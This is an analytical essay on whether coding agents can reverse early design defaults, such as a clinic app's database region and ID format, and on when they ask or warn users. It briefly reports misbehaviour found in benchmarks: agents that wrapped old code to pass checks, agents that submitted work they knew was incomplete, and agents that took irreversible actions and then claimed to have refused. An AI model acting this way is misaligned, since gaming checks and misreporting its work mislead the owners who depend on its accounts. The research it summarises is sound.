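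The researchers would need to interpret the six-month result separately, because by then the apps would hold real data and be harder to move. Someone who keeps host A at that point may prefer it, or may only want to avoid the move. To tell which, the researchers could offer a random half of the participants a free migration to the other host. If many more people switched in that half than in the other, the difficulty of moving, rather than satisfaction, had been keeping them with the default.

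## Can agents make reversal cheap?

The strongest objection to worrying about defaults is that if an agent can rewrite a whole application in a day, the owner can ask for a different framework or database, so an earlier agent's choice may hardly matter. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN", and that the makers of one large program could now have it "in probably any language they want in roughly a week or two".

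The objection is that reworking dependent code, which used to be a large part of the work of switching, is becoming almost effortless. Precedents would then matter much less, since an agent that copied a pattern into forty files could also remove it from all forty.

### Google's migrations

Google was among the first companies to publish figures. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's advertising software, which has more than 500 million lines of code, stored dozens of kinds of ID as 32-bit integers. These can't go above 2,147,483,647, and Google expected to run out of IDs. Allowing larger IDs meant changing tens of thousands of places in the code, which Google estimated would take hundreds of engineer-years by hand.

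An engineer instead chose an ID, and a search tool listed the code that used it. A version of Google's Gemini model rewrote that code, and other programs built and tested the result. The engineer then corrected the model's mistakes and sent the changes to the teams that owned each part of the code.

*Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 of these migrations, which three developers carried out over twelve months. The model made 69% of the 93,574 edits, and the developers estimated, without a control group, that it halved the total time. An earlier migration of one ID by hand had taken about two years. Both papers are Google's accounts of its own work.

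The model saved a smaller share of the time than its share of the edits because writing code was only part of the job. If writing code takes up a share *w* of a project and a model makes it *k* times as fast, then:

time remaining = (1 − *w*) + *w* ÷ *k*

If writing the changes takes 60% of the time (*w*) and a model makes it 10 times faster (*k*), 46% of the original time remains, and faster writing alone cannot reduce that below 40%. At Google, people still had to review the changes and release them gradually. In another migration, a team updated 5,359 test files in three months with the model's help, but it limited how many changes it produced each week because reviewers were the bottleneck.

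Google's ID migration resembles the clinic's problem with numeric patient IDs, but it was easier in one respect. Google made room for longer numbers without changing the existing ones, whereas the clinic would have to replace its existing IDs.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much faster case, in which Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, Anthropic's program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes had caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Claude took 11 days to translate the 535,496 lines, a job that Sumner estimated would have taken a small team a full year by hand, with no time for other improvements.

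Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. The first full run went wrong within two minutes because copies of Claude were interfering with one another's unfinished work. He changed the instructions and ran 64 copies in four separate folders. Two other copies checked each change for faults without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. One of these reviewers found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days, and when something went wrong he corrected the process instead of the code.

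Willison reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June and quotes Sumner as saying "barely anyone noticed". The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, so this too is a company's account of its own success. But a serious failure in a product as widely used as Claude Code would have been hard to hide.

The conditions for Bun's rewrite were unusually favourable. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely thorough tests and a willingness to spend heavily. Bun's tests make about a million checks, and they could run against both versions because they are written in TypeScript. The clinic owner has no such tests and can't read the code.

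Sumner also chose to keep Bun's design and have Claude translate the code as literally as possible. Bun's users could keep using the same commands, and Bun had no customer records to convert. The project therefore involved almost only the code, one of the three parts of switching cost.

### What happens in controlled tests

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could replace a program's language, framework, build tools or platform (the kind of system it runs on), using 20 real open-source projects. Agents had 6 to 30 hours per project, with no internet access or human help. Eight models at various effort settings made 520 attempts in all.

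Each attempt had to pass three stages. First, a model checked whether the agent had really replaced the old technology. The new version then had to match the original on all of several thousand prepared checks. Finally, six other agents spent up to an hour each looking for differences the checks had missed. The researchers scored the last stage on a scale, but accepted a migration outright only if none of the six agents found a difference.

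| What the agent had to replace | Attempts | Replaced it | Also passed every check | Also survived all six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build tools | 78 | 63 | 34 | 6 |
| Platform | 78 | 45 | 17 | 4 |
| Framework | 182 | 132 | 25 | 14 |
| Language | 182 | 100 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 520 | 340 | 88 | 28 |

Only 5.4% of attempts succeeded completely. Another 30 attempts passed every prepared check but failed the first stage, sometimes because the agent had kept the old code and wrapped it in a thin new layer. An owner who tested only whether the booking page still worked could not tell such a wrapper from a real migration.

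The standard is strict, since one mistake in thousands of checks counts as failure. Of the 340 attempts that replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the checks, which might be good enough for a small booking app, depending on which checks fail. When agents moved one website from the Vue framework to React, four models failed the same single check out of 21,769. The new site used a different form of web address, which broke every bookmark and shared link. That failure would matter more than most to a clinic that has emailed links to patients for a year.

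The most successful setup, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, completed 5 of the 20 migrations at an average cost of $75 per attempt, or about $300 per success, but someone still has to tell the 5 good results from the 15 bad ones.

*ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving Java applications among three frameworks. Human experts had already written each of the 34 applications in all three, so every task was possible. On the five larger applications, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced code that compiled in 87% of attempts and started in 40%, but its overall test pass rate was 12%. Across the five agents tested, only one of the 204 tasks led to a fully equivalent application. The pass rate was 14% for moves to the Quarkus framework and 2% for moves to Jakarta EE, so how easily an owner can leave a default may depend on what they want to replace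 it with.

These results don't contradict Sumner's. The benchmarks used different models, had no human supervisor and required exact equivalence. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but organising the work better does seem to help. *CodeMeepo* (Habibi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a team of agents to translate nine projects into other languages. It used tests that the agents could not alter, and compared the old and new versions to find missing parts. The system passed 18% more tests than another multi-agent system using the same model.

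A clinic could use part of this method. Before changing anything, an agent would record how the old app responds to a few hundred typical requests, and the clinic would store those responses where the migrating agent can't edit them. This would catch many mistakes in the code, but it wouldn't show whether a year of patient records had survived the move. Neither benchmark tests that, since both evaluate a freshly built copy of the software instead of a live service with customers.

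### What remains of the clinic's bill

Of the five things that make a default hard to reverse, agents help most with code tied to one supplier. In the earlier storage example, an agent might cut 15 hours of code changes to one, though a person would also need some time to check the result. Keeping all the storage calls in one shared file is therefore less useful than it used to be.

An agent can write all the programs needed to migrate stored data, but it can't get password hashes that the old login service won't release.

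Agents can't make Google move a Firestore database, though they can make it easier to build a second one elsewhere. The laboratory will still change its software on its own schedule, even if it has coding agents too. In the meantime, the clinic's agent can keep the old patient numbers working alongside new ones, which reduces the problems the old choice causes but doesn't reverse it. Duties under a licence or contract remain, regardless of what code the agent writes. If someone has already copied the patient records, new code can't undo that.

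Two of the clinic's defaults show how much difference this makes. In the earlier example, moving the database out of the US after a year took 60 hours. Suppose that replacing the numeric patient IDs would also take 60 hours, and that each change would be worth 40 hours of work to the owner. The breakdown of the hours below is invented.

| Work | Region, by hand | Region, with an agent | IDs, by hand | IDs, with an agent |
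|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the app's code | 25 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| Converting and copying data | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks by clinic staff | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Dealing with the laboratory, patients and other outsiders | 12 | 10 | 40 | 38 |
| Total hours | 60 | 26 | 60 | 46 |

On these figures, the objection holds for the region, because the agent cuts the work of moving the database to under 40 hours and so reopens that choice. It doesn't hold for the IDs, because most of the work of changing them lies outside the clinic. Even if an agent did all the code and data work instantly, 42 hours would remain, which is still over 40.

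The table leaves out the weekend offline and the risk that the migration goes wrong. If a bad fault would take 100 hours to fix, a 14% chance of one would cancel the gain from moving the database. An owner who can't read the code would find that risk hard to estimate, and the benchmark results suggest that it isn't negligible when an agent works unsupervised.

### Does custom code keep options open?

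Agents tend to write components themselves, and this tendency grew stronger with Fable 5. It seems to keep later choices open, because there is no supplier to leave and a later agent can read and rewrite the code.

But custom code also generates the numeric patient IDs, and they are among the hardest of the clinic's defaults to undo. Owning that code doesn't help once other people's systems contain the IDs.

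Custom code also leaves the clinic with work that a supplier would otherwise do. When someone finds a flaw in a popular login package, its maintainers usually publish a repair, but nobody will publish one for the clinic's own login. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the comparison as a sum, which in simplified form is:

cost of building = writing + checking + moving data + hosting and upkeep + expected cost of failures

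Agents clearly reduce the first term. Malo and colleagues treat their effect on checking, upkeep and failures as an open question.

Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that owning the code protects a company from lock-in to an application's supplier but makes it depend on the companies that provide AI models and computing power. He considers this dependence less binding, because several providers offer similar models and the code can move between them. Even so, he advises buying healthcare record systems from certified suppliers, because a company that builds its own takes on the legal and regulatory burden. He reasons from economic theory and doesn't measure what companies have paid to switch. The clinic's app falls somewhere between a simple booking tool, which he would probably build, and a patient record system, which he would buy.

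Malo and colleagues analysed answers from 13,338 people in Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey who build software for use in their own organisations. Most wrote small scripts (77.3%) or internal tools for their team (63.0%), and only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor. If agents had made it easy to leave suppliers, we might expect more people to be doing so.

That figure is weak evidence that leaving is still expensive, since many of these people may have had no vendor they wanted to replace. It also doesn't count purchases that never happened. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which Malo and colleagues also cite, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the functionality with coding agents. The two results are compatible because it is generally easier to avoid a supplier at the start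 than to leave one that already holds the data.

### Depending on the agent

An owner who counts on a cheap rewrite later also assumes that a capable agent will be available then at a reasonable price. According to Gergely, US export controls made Fable, the model used for the Bun rewrite, unavailable for a time in 2026. Access later returned, but a company halfway through a migration might have had to stop or finish with another model.

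*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) calls the wider problem "software production lock-in". An organisation can adapt its instructions, tests, tools and working habits so closely to one AI system that it struggles to develop software with any other. It may own all its code and be free to change hosting providers, yet still depend on the AI system's provider to change the code.

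Schieferdecker and Klotz both make conceptual arguments, and they disagree mainly about how hard it is to switch AI providers. Klotz's view seems right for a small project whose code, tests and instructions are all in ordinary files. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor can all work on such files, so the clinic could try another agent in an afternoon. Schieferdecker's concern fits better where one company's product stores much of what the agent needs, such as saved conversations, automated workflows or connections to other services.

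An owner can also depend on the same company in both ways. For example, an owner who had built the app with Dots and published it through ChatGPT Sites would normally ask OpenAI's agent to move it off OpenAI's platform.

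## Do agents ask or warn before a hard-to-reverse choice?

In Amplifying's February 2026 survey, Claude Code answered 136 of 2,430 open prompts (5.6%) with a clarifying question instead of a choice. Such a question could help the clinic owner most on the first day, when answering "Which country should the patient records be in?" takes a minute. In the earlier example, moving the records a year later takes 26 hours, even with an agent's help.

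The 5.6% is a minimum, because Ong and Vikati counted questions only among the 357 replies that had no identifiable main pick. If Claude Code recommended PostgreSQL and also asked how many patients the clinic had, the reply counted as a pick. In another 68 replies, the agent asked for permission to go ahead but didn't ask what the user needed.

Claude Code was most often cautious about feature flags and background jobs, which are tasks an app runs out of sight, such as sending reminders overnight. Before setting up background jobs, for example, it asked how many to expect and whether they had to survive a restart. The survey gives no count of questions by category, but the share of replies without a pick sets an upper limit on replies that only asked something:

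| Category | Replies without a pick | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flags | 55 of 135 | 41% |
| Background jobs | 35 of 90 | 39% |
| Login | 26 of 135 | 19% |
| Hosting | 23 of 135 | 17% |
| Databases | 10 of 135 | 7% |

Claude Code hesitated far more over feature flags, which are often one line in a settings file, than over databases, which are among the hardest things to replace. This may be reasonable, since PostgreSQL suits most small apps, while the right tool for background jobs depends on the workload. But the pattern suggests that the agent asks when the right tool is unclear, regardless of how hard that tool would be to replace later.

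### Tests that hide part of the task

Researchers can test more directly whether agents ask questions by withholding information they need. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 detailed reports of software problems, removing important details. Another copy of GPT-4o played a user who had the full report. The six models they tested almost never asked questions unless the prompt encouraged it. With the strongest encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions for 82% of the shortened reports and 3% of the complete ones, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. When required to ask questions about the shortened reports, Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports.

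Those models are old now, and a harder test has results for current ones. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, altered 300 programming and database-query tasks so that each had three to five gaps. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous instruction or two instructions that contradicted each other, and many came to light only after the agent had begun work. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who gave a useful answer only if the question concerned one of the gaps. The score for asking combines two shares:

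precision = questions about real gaps ÷ all questions

recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that covers four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

In the first results, from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the programming tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information, and 9% when it had to ask for some of it. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often detected the gap and wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

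Newer models do far better in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking for early December 2026, which covers both kinds of task. The score is unlabelled but is probably the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77% |
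| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 80% |

Opus 4.6 scored 38% here and 24% in the original results, so a change in the test conditions may account for some of the improvement, but it can't account for most. An agent can rarely pass one of these tasks without asking about every gap, so Fable 5.2 must have found all the gaps in most tasks at least once.

These agents learn from the prompt that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't work out. The clinic owner is unlikely to type that, and the owner's project starts empty, which makes gaps harder to see. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no database to explore, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

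HiL-Bench included only gaps that prevented a correct solution, had a single right answer and were impossible to guess. The region of the clinic's database meets none of these conditions. The booking app works in any region, several regions may be acceptable, and the agent can fill in "US" without causing an error. HiL-Bench therefore excludes most hard-to-reverse defaults, because an agent can finish the task without asking about them.

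### A client who wants new software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to the clinic's. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request for new software and could question a simulated client without limit. It then built the software without further help, and a task counted as solved only if the software passed every acceptance test.

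For two models, the researchers also measured how much the answers helped:

| Model | Solved without asking | Solved after asking | Solved with full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models in the main test, solving 67% of the tasks after asking. These large gains came from questions the models asked before any code existed, when the clinic's choices are easiest to change.

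*SWE-Clar* measures how well agents ask when told to, because its instructions required them to clarify important details. It can't show how often they would ask unprompted. The agents were also free to choose the internal design. An acceptance test might check whether a late cancellation earns a refund, but an app would pass that test whether it stored its records in Virginia or Frankfurt, so an agent would gain nothing by asking the client about the region.

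### Telling an important gap from a trivial one

An agent that is willing to ask questions can still ask about the wrong things. In the original HiL-Bench results, 26% to 57% of a model's questions concerned a real gap, depending on the model and the type of task.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) has figures for newer models, though for agents that operate ordinary computer programs and not for coding agents. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, the agents asked 609 questions:

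| What the question concerned | Share |
|---|---|
| A requirement the user had left out | 24% |
| A requirement the user had already stated | 53% |
| No requirement at all | 23% |

On tasks that changed something, the agents asked questions in 78% of cases when the user had requested a review first, mostly to get confirmation, and in 16% when the user had told them to act. A clinic owner who adds "check with me before you start" may therefore get more questions. But if coding agents ask as these agents did, many of the questions will repeat what the owner has already said, and the agent may still not mention the region.

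*Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, then used the results to design training meant to teach models which questions are worth asking. Importance here means the effect on finishing the current task. By that measure, the format of patient IDs is trivial, because the app runs equally well with numbers or random letters.

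### OpenAI's rules on assumptions and irreversible actions

A developer could close this gap by telling its models to treat design choices differently. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that an agent unsure of what the user wants should act cautiously and minimize the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. The agent should also prefer methods that are easy to reverse, and make backups before taking a step that can't easily be undone.

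Nearly all the examples are actions with an immediate effect, such as buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files. In one, a user asks for help clearing out an inbox, and the model answer proposes archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them. No example involves choosing a database, a login system or an ID format.

Some of the wording is broad enough to cover such choices. OpenAI wants its models to avoid bad surprises, which it defines as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" from actions the user may not have meant to allow. Storing patient records in the wrong country would fit. OpenAI also wants them to be open about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. An agent that applied these principles to the clinic would mention the region, but it would have to work out for itself that they apply.

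Other passages favor going ahead, saying that models should avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions" and make reasonable assumptions if uncertainty remains. OpenAI reasons that constant requests for approval are impractical and can train users to confirm everything automatically. The low refusal rates in Anthropic's test of permission prompts support the second concern. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, likewise says that models working as agents are "expected to fill in details autonomously" while controlling their effects on the world.

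These instructions are compatible if the agent can tell which details are trivial. A numeric ID looks trivial on the first day, so an agent could follow the rules and still not mention it. The preference for reversible methods may be more useful here than the rules about asking. It would favour giving each patient a second, random ID for outside use, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require an answer from the owner.

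OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and openness about a model's limits, along with smaller edits. None of the named changes deals with assumptions or side effects. OpenAI also warns in the 2025 version that its released models do not yet fully follow the document, so the rules are evidence of what the company intends but only a rough guide to what Codex does.

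### Plans and question menus

Coding agents can already ask the user to choose; Trinh and colleagues mention Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool and the interactive modes of Codex and Cursor. They argue that agents rarely use these at the right time. That fits their April results, but it may be less true of newer models.

A default is easier for the owner to notice in a question than in a plan. In a plan, "set up a hosted PostgreSQL database" may be one line among thirty, and the owner has to recognise it as a choice before objecting. A question about the database separates that choice from the rest and can show the alternatives. However, an agent can only ask about choices it recognises, so if it never considered the hosting region, it won't ask about it.

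A recommendation in a menu can also act like a default. An owner with no technical knowledge has good reason to pick the host marked as recommended, but would at least learn that the app has a host and that others exist.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a research prototype built around asking the programmer to settle design decisions. The agent keeps the answers in a list that both can edit. It links each decision to a description of how the code should behave, so the programmer can check whether the code matches. The design deliberately slows programmers down to keep them involved, based on the view that people who only review an agent's plan become passive. A programmer could use the list a year later to find out why the IDs are numeric, but only if the agent had asked about them.

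### Tests of reversibility

No published test appears to score whether a coding agent warns users that a design choice will become hard to change. The closest tests cover single actions. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes tasks in which two records matched the user's request. When Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match in 63% of runs, but only after it had made an irreversible cancellation. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

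Many agents respond to visible signs that something depends on a record. In another set of tasks in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, users asked for an action on a record and said that nothing of a certain kind depended on it. Of the 27 agents that nearly always acted when this claim was true, 15 acted in at most a quarter of runs when the information in front of them showed it was false. This is encouraging for changes to an established app. On the clinic's first day, though, the agent has no invoices or laboratory files to find, so nothing in the project shows that anything will depend on the patient numbers.

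*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rates agents' tool calls by how reversible they are. Its five-level scale runs from R0, for calls that only read information, to R4, for effects that can't be undone, such as a message sent to outsiders. The researchers rated 536 tools, and their software asks the user before any call at R2 or above. Even single calls were hard to rate. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI model's help, only 75 matched the original.

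The scale describes what can be restored after a call, given who has seen or used the result. In one experiment, an agent's tool created a table with automatically numbered records in SQLite, and the researchers then deleted it, leaving only an empty internal table for keeping count. By this standard, creating the clinic's table of patients would correctly be rated almost perfectly reversible on the first day, but the rating wouldn't show that the numbers will later appear in hundreds of emails. Reversibility can also change quickly. Waghmare and Sufi show that if someone adds a record before the table is deleted, the deletion restores the database's original state but destroys that person's work.

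A test of warnings could borrow its scoring from HiL-Bench. Researchers would give an agent an open prompt, list every choice it made, and have experienced programmers mark the ones likely to harden. Precision would be the share of the agent's warnings that concerned those choices, and recall the share of those choices it warned about. Suppose an app involves 40 choices, four of them hard to reverse:

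| What the agent does | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about nothing | none to score | 0% | 0% |
| Warns about all 40 | 10% | 100% | 18% |
| Warns about three of the four, and one easy choice | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Such a score might also help to train agents. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions on programming tasks. It is unknown whether training a model to warn about the later consequences of a choice would carry over to other kinds of task in the same way, since the model would get no error message or failed test to learn from.

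The scoring would also have to account for timing. A warning about a Firestore database's location is of little use once the agent has created the database and filled it with appointments, but a warning about numeric patient IDs still helps after the agent has written the code, as long as the owner sees it before the first email goes out.

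## When should an agent flag a choice, and how?

Flagging a choice means telling the user that it will be hard to reverse and what the alternatives are. If the clinic's app involves 40 choices and the agent flags all of them, the owner will probably stop reading before reaching the four that matter. The agent needs a way to judge whether flagging a choice is worth the trouble it causes.

### Weighing a question against its cost

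A simple rule is to flag a choice when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *a*

- *p* is the chance that the owner, if they understood the alternatives, would choose differently from the agent.
- *q* is the chance that asking brings out this different answer. It is low if the owner skips the question or doesn't understand it.
- *L* is the extra cost of changing the choice later instead of now.
- *a* is the cost of the interruption.

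If the agent says nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the loss remains only when the question fails, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. The question is worth the difference, *p* × *q* × *L*. The table applies the rule to two choices with invented numbers, assuming that each question takes the owner 5 minutes.

| Choice | *p* | *q* | *L* | Value of asking | Ask? |
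|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to keep the clinic's database | 0.1 | 0.5 | 80 hours | 4 hours | Yes |
| Which library of ready-made buttons to use | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 hours | about 3 minutes | No |
| The database again, after too many prompts | 0.1 | 0.01 | 80 hours | 4.8 minutes | No |

The owner is three times as likely to disagree about the buttons, but an agent can replace them in 12 minutes. Even if the owner always gave the right answer, asking would save only 3.6 minutes on average.

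The 80 hours for the database are the 60 hours of work in the earlier example plus 20 for the weekend offline and the risk of faults. If an agent helps with the move and cuts the work to 26 hours, *L* falls to 46 hours and the question is still worth 2.3 hours. *L* also can't exceed the value of the better region, because the owner can keep the US region instead of moving the database. If that value is 40 hours, the question is worth 2 hours.

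The third row shows why an agent can't judge each question separately. Suppose a question about buttons makes the owner slightly less attentive and lowers *q* for the database question from 0.50 to 0.49. The owner then loses another 4.8 minutes on average, which nearly doubles the total time lost by asking about buttons.

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the general version on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. Before each step, the model estimated how a user might answer a question and how much better it could then do. It asked only if the gain exceeded a set penalty for asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.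 The researchers told the model the stakes, for example by making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, but a coding agent would have to estimate them itself.

### Asking before the work starts

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, took 84 tasks with something missing from the instructions and supplied the missing part at different points in the work. These are their results for one set of tasks, in which agents had to use various software tools:

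| When the agent got the information | Tasks solved, goal unclear | Tasks solved, data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Information about the goal lost most of its value once the agent had done 30% of the work, and very late information could be worse than none.

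Late answers helped more when the agents were repairing existing code and the missing information was a rule or limit. The agents solved 81% of these tasks if they learned the rule after 10% of the work, 68% if they learned it after 90%, and 56% if they never learned it. A requirement to keep patient records in one country most resembles this case. But the scores measure only whether the agent finished its task, and none of the agents had to move a year of existing bookings. For the clinic, the more important deadline is the day the first real patient registers.

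### Do people stop reading?

People ignore warnings they see too often, and the rule fails if *q* drops far enough. Research on computer security gives some idea of how far it might drop.

*Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, records how people responded to more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings in 2013. People clicked past only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, so warnings can work. But they clicked past 70.2% of the warnings Chrome showed when it could not confirm a site's identity. They dismissed the most common version of that warning fastest and most often.

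In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed 102 people for three weeks as they installed phone apps. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for certain risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. Participants saw about five permission notices each weekday. Those who always saw the same design rejected 87% of the risky apps at first and 55% by the end. When the design kept changing, the rate fell only to 76%. People became more careful again after a day or more without notices.

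If *q* for the database question fell in the same proportion as with the unchanging notices, from 0.5 to about 0.32, the question would still be worth 2.5 hours. Refusals fell more steeply in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, from about 17% to 5%, and the same proportional decline in *q* would leave the question worth a little over an hour. Neither experiment measured answers to design questions, but both suggest that fatigue alone is unlikely to make the most valuable questions pointless. Fatigue matters more for choices that are only just worth asking about.

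Three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found that people who had learned to dismiss ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. An agent that has just asked for permission to run 30 commands should therefore not put a question about the database in the same kind of box with the same "yes" button.

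Experienced reviewers show a similar pattern with agents' code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while leaving 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, so the agents may simply have improved.

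A reversibility check doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent sessions and found that their software would have prompted for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. To protect *q*, an agent probably needs a limit on the number of questions as well as a test for each one. It could collect the possible questions, rank them by *p* × *q* × *L*, and put the top three or four to the owner in one sitting.

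An agent could also reuse earlier answers, but it shouldn't treat every past "yes" as a preference. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of software practitioners said they had become less careful about agents' permission requests over time. The researchers advise against reading repeated approval as a stable preference. For example, an owner who accepted a US database for a test project has not thereby decided where to store patient records.

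### Owners who cannot judge the answer

Asking the owner does little good if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

A confused owner can also reject a default that was right. Let *r* be the chance that an owner for whom the default was right switches away from it by mistake, and assume that this mistake also costs *L*. Then:

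value of asking = *p* × *q* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *r* × *L*

With the database figures, the first part is 4 hours. If *r* is 5%, the second part is 3.6 hours, which leaves only 24 minutes. At 6%, the question does more harm than good. Asking about a default that suits nearly everyone is therefore risky, because the question could mislead many more people than it could help.

The best remedy is to ask for facts the owner knows. A clinic owner may not know Amazon's names for its regions, so instead of asking "Do you want us-east-1 or eu-central-1?", the agent can ask "Does any law or contract say which country patient records must stay in?" and work out the region from the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests this division of work with tasks in which a person holds a few missing facts and the agent has to find the ones that could change its plan. The tasks are mathematical, so a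 program can calculate exactly how much each fact matters, but no one can do that for the design of a booking app.

The owner may not know the legal answer either, so the agent should include "I don't know" as an option. If the owner picks it, the agent could suggest whom to ask and build with made-up patient records until the owner finds out.

The question should also include the consequence, since few people look for more detail. Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of the warnings about a site's identity. Permission prompts often show a technical command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging files, links 31 of the reports to prompts that didn't tell users what they were approving. A warning such as "Changing this after patients register could take weeks" gives the owner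 a reason to stop and think, even if they have never heard of a database region.

### Costs the agent cannot foresee

An agent will ask too rarely if it underestimates *L* and too often if it overestimates it. There is little evidence on how well agents predict the later downsides of a design choice. The closest evidence is on a much easier prediction, how long the agent itself will take to complete a task. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked recent agents to predict this, and most of the predictions were too high.

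For a choice like the database, however, the estimate can be very wrong without changing the decision. Asking takes 5 minutes and is expected to save 4 hours, so it would still save time if the true *L* were only a fortieth of the estimate. Precision matters for choices near the threshold, where asking unnecessarily or failing to ask loses little time.

An agent can also measure part of the work a later change would take. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that one trial run helped predict what a coding task would cost, and worked better than an earlier approach of asking the model beforehand. On the first day, an agent could try moving a copy of the clinic's app to another host and record how much code it had to change. The trial would take none of the owner's time, but it would leave out the laboratory, the emailed links and the patient records, which don't exist yet.

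For those, a checklist is probably more useful than an estimate. The agent can go through the five things that make a default hard to reverse and see which apply. Numeric patient IDs would fail this check on the first day, before anyone has received a link, because outsiders will rely on them.

### How the wording steers the answer

How an agent presents a choice can influence the answer. Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked past 33.0% of warnings about a website's identity in Firefox and 70.2% of the same kind of warning in Chrome. The browsers' users and settings also differed, so the warnings' design may not explain the whole gap. Akhawe and Felt still conclude that how people experience a warning can strongly affect what they do.

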